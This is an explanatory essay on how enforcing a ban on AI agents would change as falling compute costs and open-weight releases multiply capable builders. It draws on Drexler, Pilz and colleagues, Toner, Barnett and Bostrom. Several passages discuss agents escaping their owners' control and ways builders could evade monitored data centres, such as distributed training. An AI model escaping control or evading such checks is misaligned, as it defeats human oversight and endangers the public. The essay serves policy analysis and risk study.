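# How enforcing a ban on AI agents changes as the number of people able to build them grows

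## What a ban on AI agents would forbid and whom it must reach

A ban on AI agents would be a law or treaty forbidding anyone to build AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and act in the world with little human direction. Supporters fear that a sufficiently able agent would escape its owner's control, or would obey an owner who wanted to do great harm. How governments could enforce such a ban depends heavily on the number of capable builders, meaning the states, firms and people with the money, hardware and skill to build a banned agent.

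While only a few laboratories can build a banned agent, governments can enforce the ban through diplomacy and audits. Inspectors visit known data centres, read records of what the machines have done and question the staff. Once thousands of firms can build it, governments need a licensing system, and officials examine applications, accounts and the sales records of chip and computing suppliers. If millions of individuals can build it at home, no list of premises or licence-holders covers them, and the state would have to monitor what private people do with their own computers. A ban that ordinary people hardly notice at first could therefore eventually require surveillance of the whole population.

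How soon that point arrives, if it does, depends on what the law means by "build" and by "agent".

### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Training produces the weights. A computer runs the model on examples or practice tasks, measures how far the results fall short, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user's request. Both take compute, or processing power, which engineers measure for training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Training a leading model takes a huge amount of compute once, while answering a single request takes very little.

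A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can refuse a request or close an account. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and these developers cannot recall the copies.

An AI service performs a bounded task on request and has no continuing goals of its own. A translation program, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. The same weights can often support both a service and an agent, because much of the difference lies in what people connect to the model and what they tell it to do. An inspector who found a copy of the weights on someone's computer might not be able to tell which one the owner was running.

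### Three ways to build an agent

An owner might tell an AI agent to earn as much money as it can online and let it choose the method. The agent might then open shops, write advertisements, trade, hire freelancers and put the profits into further ventures. Someone can build such an agent by training a model, modifying one, or connecting an existing model to tools.

Training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, a vast amount of data and a team of experts. Few organisations can afford this. A ban on training would bind those few, and inspectors would look for large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

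Modifying an existing model is far cheaper than training a new one. The builder downloads an open-weight model and trains it a little further, perhaps on records of successful trades and completed business projects, or on examples that make it less likely to refuse certain requests. A competent engineer with a rented server can do this. A ban on modification would therefore have to reach software firms, university groups and many skilled amateurs, and the main trace they leave is a small server rental bill that looks much like any other customer's.

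Connecting a model to tools does not change its weights. The builder writes a short program that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, an email account and a payment account. The program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, feeds the result back to the model and repeats this loop until somebody stops it. Someone who cannot write the program can use one that someone else has published. A ban on connecting models to tools would therefore have to reach almost anyone who has a computer and is willing to spend some time on the task.

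The same forbidden product may have a few possible makers, thousands, or millions, depending on which act the law prohibits. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, since nobody has counted. The groups also depend on one another. A loop around a weak model produces an incompetent agent, so the number of people who can make a *dangerous* agent by writing a loop depends on which models they can get. A legislature might reasonably forbid only the training of very capable models and leave loops legal. That works until somebody publishes or steals the weights of a capable enough model, after which enforcers need to watch the people writing loops. Falling costs would add people to every group.

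A ban on training has a different drawback. It forbids useful services along with agents, since both can come from the same model. Whether that would be a serious loss depends on whether people need agents at all.

### Drexler's proposal: services in place of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report written at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that they mostly do not. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do bounded tasks and that together could eventually do whatever a single superintelligent agent could. Many people who worried about advanced AI at the time instead pictured such an agent, which would rewrite itself, grow far more intelligent than any human and pursue its own aims. Drexler's standard example of such a service is a translation system, which might draw on more psychology,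 history and engineering than any person knows, because such knowledge improves translations, and still only translate text.

A fixed set of services would leave gaps, and people might want a general agent to fill them. Drexler's collection therefore includes the service of developing new services. Some systems would interpret a client's request and ask for clarification, others would suggest designs, and others would build, test and monitor the result. He treats AI research the same way. If machines take over research tasks one at a time, the technology can improve faster and faster without any single system modifying itself.

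Drexler's case that agents add little follows from this. Customers and armies value an AI system for doing a task, such as designing a spacecraft, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent. An all-purpose agent would need the same abilities as the services, plus the machinery for acquiring new ones, all inside one opaque system. Drexler thinks combining them makes the engineering harder and gives the customer nothing extra. It also loses safeguards. With separate components, engineers can test each one, restrict the information it receives and set independent systems to find fault with one another's proposals.

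This part of the report met a good deal of doubt. *Comments on CAIS*, a reply to Drexler's proposal, objects that many complex tasks do not divide neatly into subtasks and that companies will want to remove people from the process. A chief executive who cannot improve on one system's advice or another's execution of it has no reason to stay. The firm then merges its services into one system and may tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to the reply, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. Companies have since started selling agents as ordinary products, which is further evidence against weak demand. It is not decisive, because Drexler counted stable agents with bounded jobs as services.

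Drexler writes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. A program that translates a sentence and stops is clearly a service, and a system told to raise a company's share price by whatever means it finds is clearly an agent. But if a developer gives the translator a lasting memory of its customers, lets it decide which documents to fetch, and lets it order work from other services, at some point it becomes an agent that the law forbids. A legislature that draws the line early in this progression bans much ordinary software, but if it draws the line late, builders can legally make systems that fall just short of it.

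Drexler thought dangerous agents could appear even if demand for them was weak. Services able to design almost anything could also design an agent, which would make building one easier. Many people also want to build a general artificial mind for its own sake, and he judged that somebody would probably succeed "unless actively prevented". In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of the report, Scott Alexander wrote that someone will do it "if only for the lulz", meaning for fun. After large language models arrived, Drexler wrote that dangerous agents could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably, in the world described by the services model, and that language models had made general agents look more directly accessible than he had once thought.

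### Whether a world of services would need policing

Readers of Drexler's report asked why nobody would assemble an agent out of services, or hire services to design one, once the services were good enough. A defender of Drexler can answer that such a person would gain nothing, since the services already do every task the agent could. That may hold for an economy as a whole, but it does not hold for everyone in it. One commenter pointed out that someone who wants more money in the bank without having to supervise anything has a strong reason to want an agent that earns it. Someone who hopes to seize power before others have prepared has a stronger reason. Better services thus reduce the number of people who need an agent but increase the number who could make one, and a ban has to deal with those who still want one.

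Drexler's own answer is to use very capable AI services to build defences before dangerous agents exist. Designers would first run simulated contests in which one side invents attacks and the other invents protections, with conditions tilted in the attackers' favour. Governments or other bodies would then install the protections, with ample resources. From then on, they would maintain surveillance thorough enough to put a reliable upper limit on the physical threat that any untrustworthy actor could pose, along with security measures to forestall such threats. Drexler expects well-designed measures to be milder than crude ones, which might involve harsh intervention or strict limits on what people may own.

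He wants people to be able to live alongside agents that do not share their values, so his plan is to contain agents more than to prohibit building them. Enforcing it means working out what an agent could physically do, whereas enforcing a ban requires knowing whether somebody has made one.

The plan needs a head start, and critics doubted that there would be one. If people can turn services into agents almost as soon as the services exist, there will be almost no time to prepare unopposed. Drexler's report gives some reason to expect a delay, since it treats self-improving agents as still requiring conceptual breakthroughs. That reason is weaker now because he later came to think that general agents had become more accessible. The plan also needs governments to act together. *Comments on CAIS* reports Drexler's belief that services would make prevention much easier, through better coordination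 and surveillance, if the political will existed. It argues in response that nobody should count on global coordination, because it is hard and people are generally bad at it.

Others accepted that the plan might work but disliked what it would require. In "CAIS is actually Orwellian", an entry in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, Steiner argued that a stable defensive order would probably have to end people's current freedom to build AI systems. It would also have to restrict unfiltered use of the most powerful services. He expected the people who already hold power to get those services first and use them to keep things as they are. He thought a world that adapted successfully would be a totalitarian police state, though he preferred that to extinction. He saw a similarity to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology will almost certainly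 devastate civilization unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

A commenter asked why Steiner's charge should apply to services in particular, since any scheme that stops people from building rogue agents seems to have the same implication. The question is fair, and if Steiner is right, his charge also applies to a ban. Another reader thought the police state could be avoided. In this reader's view, governments would need to keep armed force under the control of restricted AI systems, but they could leave household assistants unrestricted as long as those assistants couldn't get the resources to do serious damage.

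The two sides disagree about how much harm an agent could do with what an ordinary household owns, a factual question that nobody has settled. If the agent needs a factory or a laboratory, the state can guard those places. If a laptop and an internet connection are enough, guarding them achieves little, and the state is back to watching homes with a system that some later ruler might use for other purposes.

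### Deterrence, detection and interdiction

Enforcement consists of deterrence, detection and interdiction, which are easily confused. Deterrence discourages would-be builders by threatening punishment. Detection is finding out that somebody is building an agent or has built one. Interdiction is stopping the builder before the agent is finished, or stopping the agent before it does damage. In the case of the money-making agent, a court that fines a firm for last year's violation deters other firms. A cloud company that notices and reports a customer's program operating payment accounts around the clock is engaged in detection. If the company shuts the program down, that is interdiction.

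Deterrence and interdiction need information at different times. Deterrence can work even when offenders are discovered late. If the police take a year to find the culprit, the next person will still think twice, provided they fear punishment and expect to be caught. Ordinary criminal law works largely this way, which means accepting some burglaries. Interdiction requires detection before any harm occurs, so somebody has to keep watch in advance, and most of the people watched will be innocent.

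The threat of punishment can deter a laboratory, which has buildings, investors and a reputation to lose and cannot easily hide. It is less likely to deter an anonymous person with a downloaded file, who has less to lose and is much harder to find. And if a single finished agent could do irreparable harm, punishing its maker afterward would be too late. Under these conditions, a government would turn from deterrence to interdiction, which means stopping people before they finish an agent. That requires knowing in time who is building one, so a ban on agents leads to monitoring the population.

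Drexler stresses that deterrence between states also feeds arms races, because it relies on offensive weapons and each side's preparations look like a threat to the other. He therefore wanted the security services of his prepared world to be impartial and purely defensive. They would rely on surveillance and on blocking attacks, so they would need to know at all times what potentially dangerous actors can do.

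## Why the number of capable builders grows

The price of training an AI model to a given level of performance falls every year, so people who could not afford to build one last year may be able to this year. Training a program to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. In both cases the price fell by a factor of three to four each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives both examples and presents a simple model of how such price falls affect the number of people with access to a capability.

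### Two causes of falling cost

Hardware price-performance is the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys. It rises as engineers fit more transistors onto a chip and design chips specifically for AI. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the price-performance of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for training, doubled about every two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a similar figure, growth by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

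Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a builder gets from a given number of operations. It improves when researchers find better model designs or training procedures, and most published estimates also count gains from better data. For image classifiers, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

The gains multiply, because money buys operations and operations buy performance. Pilz and colleagues write this as

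p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into the performance p. Suppose a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations as it did a year ago, and reaching the same performance takes a third as many of them. The cost then falls by 1.3 × 3, or 3.9 times, in a year. With algorithms alone improving threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024, and each of those chips would also be cheaper to use.

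On these figures, algorithms account for most of the fall, which makes a ban harder to enforce. A government can inspect a chip factory, but a better training method may be a few pages of text and works on chips people already own.

### The access effect and the performance effect

When training becomes more efficient, a builder can reach the same performance for less money or higher performance for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. They illustrate both with a large company that spends heavily to advance the state of the art, a smaller firm with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little money. At first, nobody can train a model with a particular capability. As efficiency improves, the large company can train one, then the smaller firm, and eventually the individual.

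The large company also advances in the meantime. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of the same work, describes a case in which the smaller firm reaches Capability X just as the leader reaches a more dangerous Capability Y. The number of actors able to produce Capability X would rise throughout, but an observer who watched only the leaders would see the same few companies in front year after year and might conclude that the field was as concentrated as ever.

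The model makes three assumptions that are false, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge: that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only the models they have trained themselves. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest ones. That widens the leaders' advantage, but it doesn't make it more expensive for others to build abilities the leaders already have.

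The assumption that everyone has equal access to new methods may overstate how fast the ability to build agents spreads. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 when it released that model in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When companies keep their methods secret, others have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows, or rediscover the method themselves. The assumption that people use only their own models understates the speed of the spread, because anyone can download a released model and a capable thief can steal an unreleased one.

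Performance in this model also differs from ability. It is a technical score, such as how well a program predicts the next word. An ability that matters to the law may appear suddenly as that score rises, so nobody can be sure in advance how much compute Capability X will take. Some dangerous abilities take little compute from the start. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 did. But Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, and a general agent seems likely to fit that pattern.

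The model gives good reason to expect the number of capable builders to grow. Its curves are conceptual and their slopes aren't estimates, so the speed of that growth has to be measured.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether this growth matters to a rule depends on what the rule restricts. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates policies with frontier targets from policies with fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is whatever the best systems are at the time. Export controls on chips can serve such a policy because they limit how many organisations can assemble the large clusters that the best systems require. They can't stop someone from setting up eight GPUs in a basement, and eight GPUs may one day be enough to reach a fixed capability that a policy targets, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

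Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

A ban on agents with certain abilities sets a fixed threshold, even as the technology improves. Suppose the law forbids any agent that can run a business unaided, break into computer networks and copy itself to new machines. Such an agent is illegal whether it is the best in the world or ten years out of date. Enforcers could supervise every leading laboratory perfectly and still fall behind, because building such an agent would be getting cheaper for everyone else.

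Toner thinks defenders with the newest systems can, to some extent and in some cases, deal with what older systems attempt. A legislature that concluded only the frontier matters could raise the legal limit as defences improved, which would make the ban partly a frontier policy. It could do so safely only where a stronger system reliably beats a weaker one, and that is not always so. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model had helped design.

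Toner's argument is about people misusing AI, and she says it is not about systems escaping human control. But the price of building an agent falls in the same way whichever danger a government is worried about.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that training an agent with the forbidden abilities costs $100 million in the year someone first does it. If the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year, it will be about $11 million after two years and about $412,000 after five. If it falls to a tenth each year, it will be $1 million after two years and $1,000 after five.

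Governments, the largest technology companies and a few billionaires can spend $100 million on one training run. Many thousands of ordinary firms, university departments, wealthy individuals and criminal groups could spend $412,000, and millions of people could spend $1,000. They would still need skill and data. The figures exclude the cost of both, as well as salaries and failed attempts.

At the threefold rate, the price would still fall to $1,000 if the trend continued, but it would take about ten and a half years. The five extra years would give a government valuable time to prepare.

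### How fast the cost is falling

The compute needed to build AI with a given ability falls each year by a factor of about 3 to 60, according to published estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI. These estimates cover only improvements in algorithms and data, and cheaper hardware lowers the cost further.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* collects most of the estimates of algorithmic progress. Anson Ho wrote the essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues used language models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker produced another estimate in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks, or tests, on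 a common scale so that old and new models could be compared. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the high end. It is by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strong limits on AI development.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
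| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's own best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's forecast for the next year | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Scher's measurements for 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times, depending on the averaging | not given |

Estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about what to count. Since 2023, much of the improvement in leading models has come from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Estimates that cover only pre-training miss this improvement. Those that include post-training still measure it poorly, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for it.

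Scher also distinguishes progress at the frontier from catching up. Frontier progress is how much further better methods would take the leaders. Catching up is how quickly others can reproduce what the leaders have already done, and it can go faster because the followers know it is possible and often know roughly how. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. The catch-up rate is the one that matters for a ban on a fixed ability. It might well be slower if the ban came early enough, since nobody would have a forbidden agent to learn from.

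The methods are fragile. Scher chose a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, found the models that had reached each score with the least compute to date, and drew a line through them. Some lines rested on two or three models. The estimated rates of progress ranged from about 2 times a year at one score to about 30,000 at another, and a reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought this spread suggested that the method was unreliable. The reader also suspected that two inefficient models explained the high average, but when Scher removed them, the average was still 44 times a year and the median was still 16. The reader conceded the point but still thought the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune new models to do well on benchmarks. The reader did agree that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress.

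*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower estimates, all between a factor of about 3 and 4 a year, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Ho's estimate is higher because he includes post-training, and he describes the evidence as shoddy. For catching up, a factor of 3 to 20 a year seems the most defensible estimate. If the cost fell sixtyfold every year for five years, the $100 million agent would cost 13 cents, so the highest measurements shouldn't be extrapolated that far.

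Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, raise a more serious problem for the claim that ever smaller builders will catch up. Earlier work credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. These improvements and others from the literature explained a gain of less than a hundredfold in small training runs.

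They then compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the one it replaced, training both at several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy score and 29 times less to reach a hard one. By extending that trend to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. They conclude that better algorithms have helped builders with a lot of compute more than builders with little.

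If they are right, the price of reaching a given level of ability should fall quickly while doing so still takes a large training run, and more slowly as the run approaches a size an individual could afford. The worked example assumes steady declines, so its date for when individuals can build agents would then be too early. However, the experiments used very small models, and Ho notes that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test better data or post-training, which may help small builders a great deal.

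### Downloading a finished model

Most people who want a capable model will never need to train one themselves. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

If the developer of such a model publishes the weights, the price of the ability immediately drops from the cost of training to the cost of downloading the weights and renting some machines. If someone steals the weights, the price drops for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief posts them. Enforcers who had expected the price to fall gradually over ten years would face the low price immediately.

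The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For the period from January 2026, it put the lag at four months, a difference about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open model.

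These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones. Some of that difference may arise because the outside companies that host open models for testing sometimes run them badly. Even if the four-month lag were doubled, it would still be less than a year.

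In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer with a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Benchmarks probably overstate small models' abilities, so the real lag may be longer. On this record, a ban that relied on keeping an ability out of private homes could work for about a year or two after the ability first appeared, unless the companies that now publish model weights stopped doing so.

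Epoch AI's estimates also show why regulators cannot count capable builders by counting very large training runs. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and its March 2023 version scores 126 on the index. Epoch AI lists eight versions of open-weight models, released between May 2025 and January 2026, that score above 140. Each took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a fifth to a quarter as many as GPT-4. A legal threshold of 10^25 operations, set when GPT-4 was new, would cover GPT-4 and miss all eight. Some of the newer models' advantage comes from reasoning at length before answering, which takes more compute each time they run. Users pay for that compute, and a training threshold does not count it.

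### What slows the growth and what only delays it

The rising cost of leading models delays the growth in capable builders but doesn't prevent it. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. A new ability therefore starts at a higher price, but that price then falls just as fast. If the forbidden agent first cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, it would reach any given price about two years later with costs falling threefold a year, or one year later with costs falling tenfold. The higher spending may also have produced the agent sooner, which would offset some of the delay.

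The concentration of hardware is more useful to governments. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in a small number of large data centres. Each is a control point, where one inspection or refusal constrains many builders. Supervising these places can keep the number of builders down while a banned agent still takes thousands of chips, but it works less well as fewer chips are needed. Barnett adds that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, even though most remain in the United States. If hardware stopped improving completely, the 3.9-fold yearly fall calculated earlier would slow only to threefold, unless the halt also slowed research on algorithms. It might, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that better algorithms need ever larger training runs to produce gains.

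A builder might try to avoid large data centres by spreading one training run over many small sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Links between distant sites are much slower, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Both leading AI companies and small groups continue to publish methods that let each site do more on its own between exchanges. Barnett treats training across many sites as one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model without using a monitored cluster.

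Better distributed training would still require the same total number of operations, or somewhat more, so it would not make a training run cheaper. It would mainly help builders who can already afford the compute and want to hide it, or groups of small owners who pool their machines. The present technical limits therefore delay one form of evasion but have little effect on the growth in capable builders that comes from falling costs.

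Skill limits who can do original work, because large training runs are hard to engineer and relatively few people can advance the state of the art. Fewer still would work secretly for a government without someone noticing. Copying an old result takes less skill, especially when the methods and much of the code are public. Data is also a constraint, and compute prices don't include its cost. Ho reports that leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn to carry out tasks. A person with $1,000 cannot buy that, but may be able to get some of it indirectly by training on the output of an existing model.

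Secrecy about methods and data slows growth in the number of capable builders because others gain less from each discovery. Keeping model weights closed and well guarded also slows it. Both depend on a few companies continuing to keep their work private, and a single defector can undo years of restraint by the others. Restrictions on research would slow the growth more directly but would considerably reduce scientific freedom. AI systems that can do AI research would weaken all of these limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such systems could further speed up algorithmic progress, which is already rapid.

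The cost of running an agent might matter more than the cost of training it. Some models do much better when they can compute for longer on each problem. If an agent became dangerous only after running on thousands of chips for days, someone at home could do little with a copy of its weights, and governments could keep watching large data centres. This would slow the spread of the dangerous ability even after a leak, though better hardware and algorithms also make models cheaper to run.

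Nobody knows the minimum compute needed to build a dangerous agent. If it costs a few million dollars, and nobody releases or steals a finished model, the number of capable builders might level off in the thousands. Enforcing a ban would then mean supervising firms.

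## Why more builders call for more reliable prevention

If each person who can build a banned agent has even a tiny chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that somebody does grows with the number of such people. A government that wants to keep the overall risk the same must stop a larger share of attempts as the ability spreads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general and mentions AI only briefly.

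### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls and some grey ones. It has so far drawn no black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

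Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Largely because of that difficulty, and partly because of treaties, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery arranged in a particular way.

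In Bostrom's imagined history, Szilard wants to keep secret his discovery that nuclear weapons can be made from glass, metal and batteries, but he can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. The US government might close the physics departments, but the expelled students and professors would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. The government might then ban glass and seize batteries, but broken glass would still lie all over the country, people would hide batteries, and no civilization can do without metal. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. To stop them, governments would pay informers, raid homes and monitor digital communications continuously. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear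 weapons.

An agent that takes thousands of specialised chips to build is more like a real nuclear bomb than the easily made one in Bostrom's story, because the chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to get. If people could build the same agent with a home computer and a downloaded file, governments would be in much the same position as the government in that story, trying to control materials that everybody already has.

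### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more precise version, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

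- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
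- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression. He set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted a level of harm at which people who strongly dislike surveillance, or who value national sovereignty, might accept much more surveillance or a world government to prevent it.

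He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also does not imply that civilization is doomed, since states could leave the semi-anarchic condition in time.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely, as with the easy bomb. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it, as in a nuclear stand-off where the side that strikes first survives. In Type-2b, a great many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as they would if global warming were several times worse than it is. Type-0 covers accidents, in which even well-coordinated, well-meaning people would go ahead with a technology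 because its risk is hidden.

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom thinks this might not count as a vulnerability. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, it would count, because only one group anywhere would have to succeed. He expects that somebody would do so within a few years, and he notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

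### The chance of at least one violation

Suppose that N people can build a banned agent and that each has a probability p of building one in a given year, independently of the others. Each person complies with probability 1 − p, so all of them comply with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the table, p is one in a million. The last column gives the share of attempts enforcers would have to stop to keep the yearly chance of a completed violation at or below 1%.

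| Capable builders | Average attempts per year | Chance of at least one | Share enforcers must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001% | none |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% | none |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% | about 99.8% |

With 5 million builders, enforcers must stop all but about one attempt in 500. The yearly chance rises gradually between the rows, passing 1% at about 10,000 builders and 50% at about 700,000.

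Ordinary policing does not come close to stopping 499 attempts out of 500. Bostrom points out that murders continue even in well-run states that try hard to prevent them. A 1% yearly chance is fairly high for an irreversible disaster, since it amounts to about 40% over fifty years. A government that planned for the long term would probably want a lower limit, which would require stopping an even larger share of attempts.

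The one-in-a-million value of p is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that punishment cannot deter, but that is a share of people, and p is a yearly rate. Suppose 5 of the 5 million builders belong to the residual and each has a 5% chance of acting in a given year. The chance of at least one violation is then about 23%, and enforcers would have to stop about 96% of attempts to reduce it to 1%. That is easier than stopping 99.8%, but still very demanding.

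The formula also assumes that people act independently, but attempts would probably cluster. Somebody might publish a simple kit for building agents, or one attack might inspire others. Bostrom expects the first use of an easily made bomb to make the idea familiar everywhere. If the average number of attempts stayed the same, clustering would lower the average yearly chance of a violation, but enforcers would face many attempts at once in some years.

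### Five laboratories and five million people

A small number of builders is not necessarily safe. If five laboratories each have a 10% chance of breaking the ban in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A laboratory's chance of breaking the ban could easily be far above one in a million, because investors, a national government and competitors may all press it to continue. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could create a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few actors face strong incentives. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks.

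The choices of five laboratories also depend on one another. A laboratory has a strong reason to cheat first if it expects its competitors to cheat, and much less reason if it can see them complying. An agreement with inspections can therefore lower the chance of a violation at all five at once. Bringing the yearly chance of at least one violation down from 41% to 1% would mean reducing each laboratory's chance from 10% to about 0.2%. That is a large reduction, but negotiators can offer money, security guarantees or access to shared research in exchange. The same dependence makes the agreement fragile, because the discovery of one violation could lead the other four laboratories to stop complying.

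Nobody can negotiate with 5 million people, most of whom have given no sign that they might build an agent. A legislature can threaten them all with prison, which should make those who fear prison less likely to build one. Bostrom argues that this threat would not be enough for a sufficiently destructive technology, because members of the apocalyptic residual would go ahead even if they were certain to get caught.

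Reducing the number of such people would not help much either. Halving p from one in a million would lower the yearly chance of a violation from 99.3% to about 92%. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the total risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. A future technology might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could therefore vary by several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers would prevent devastation only if the number needed lay between the old total and the new one.

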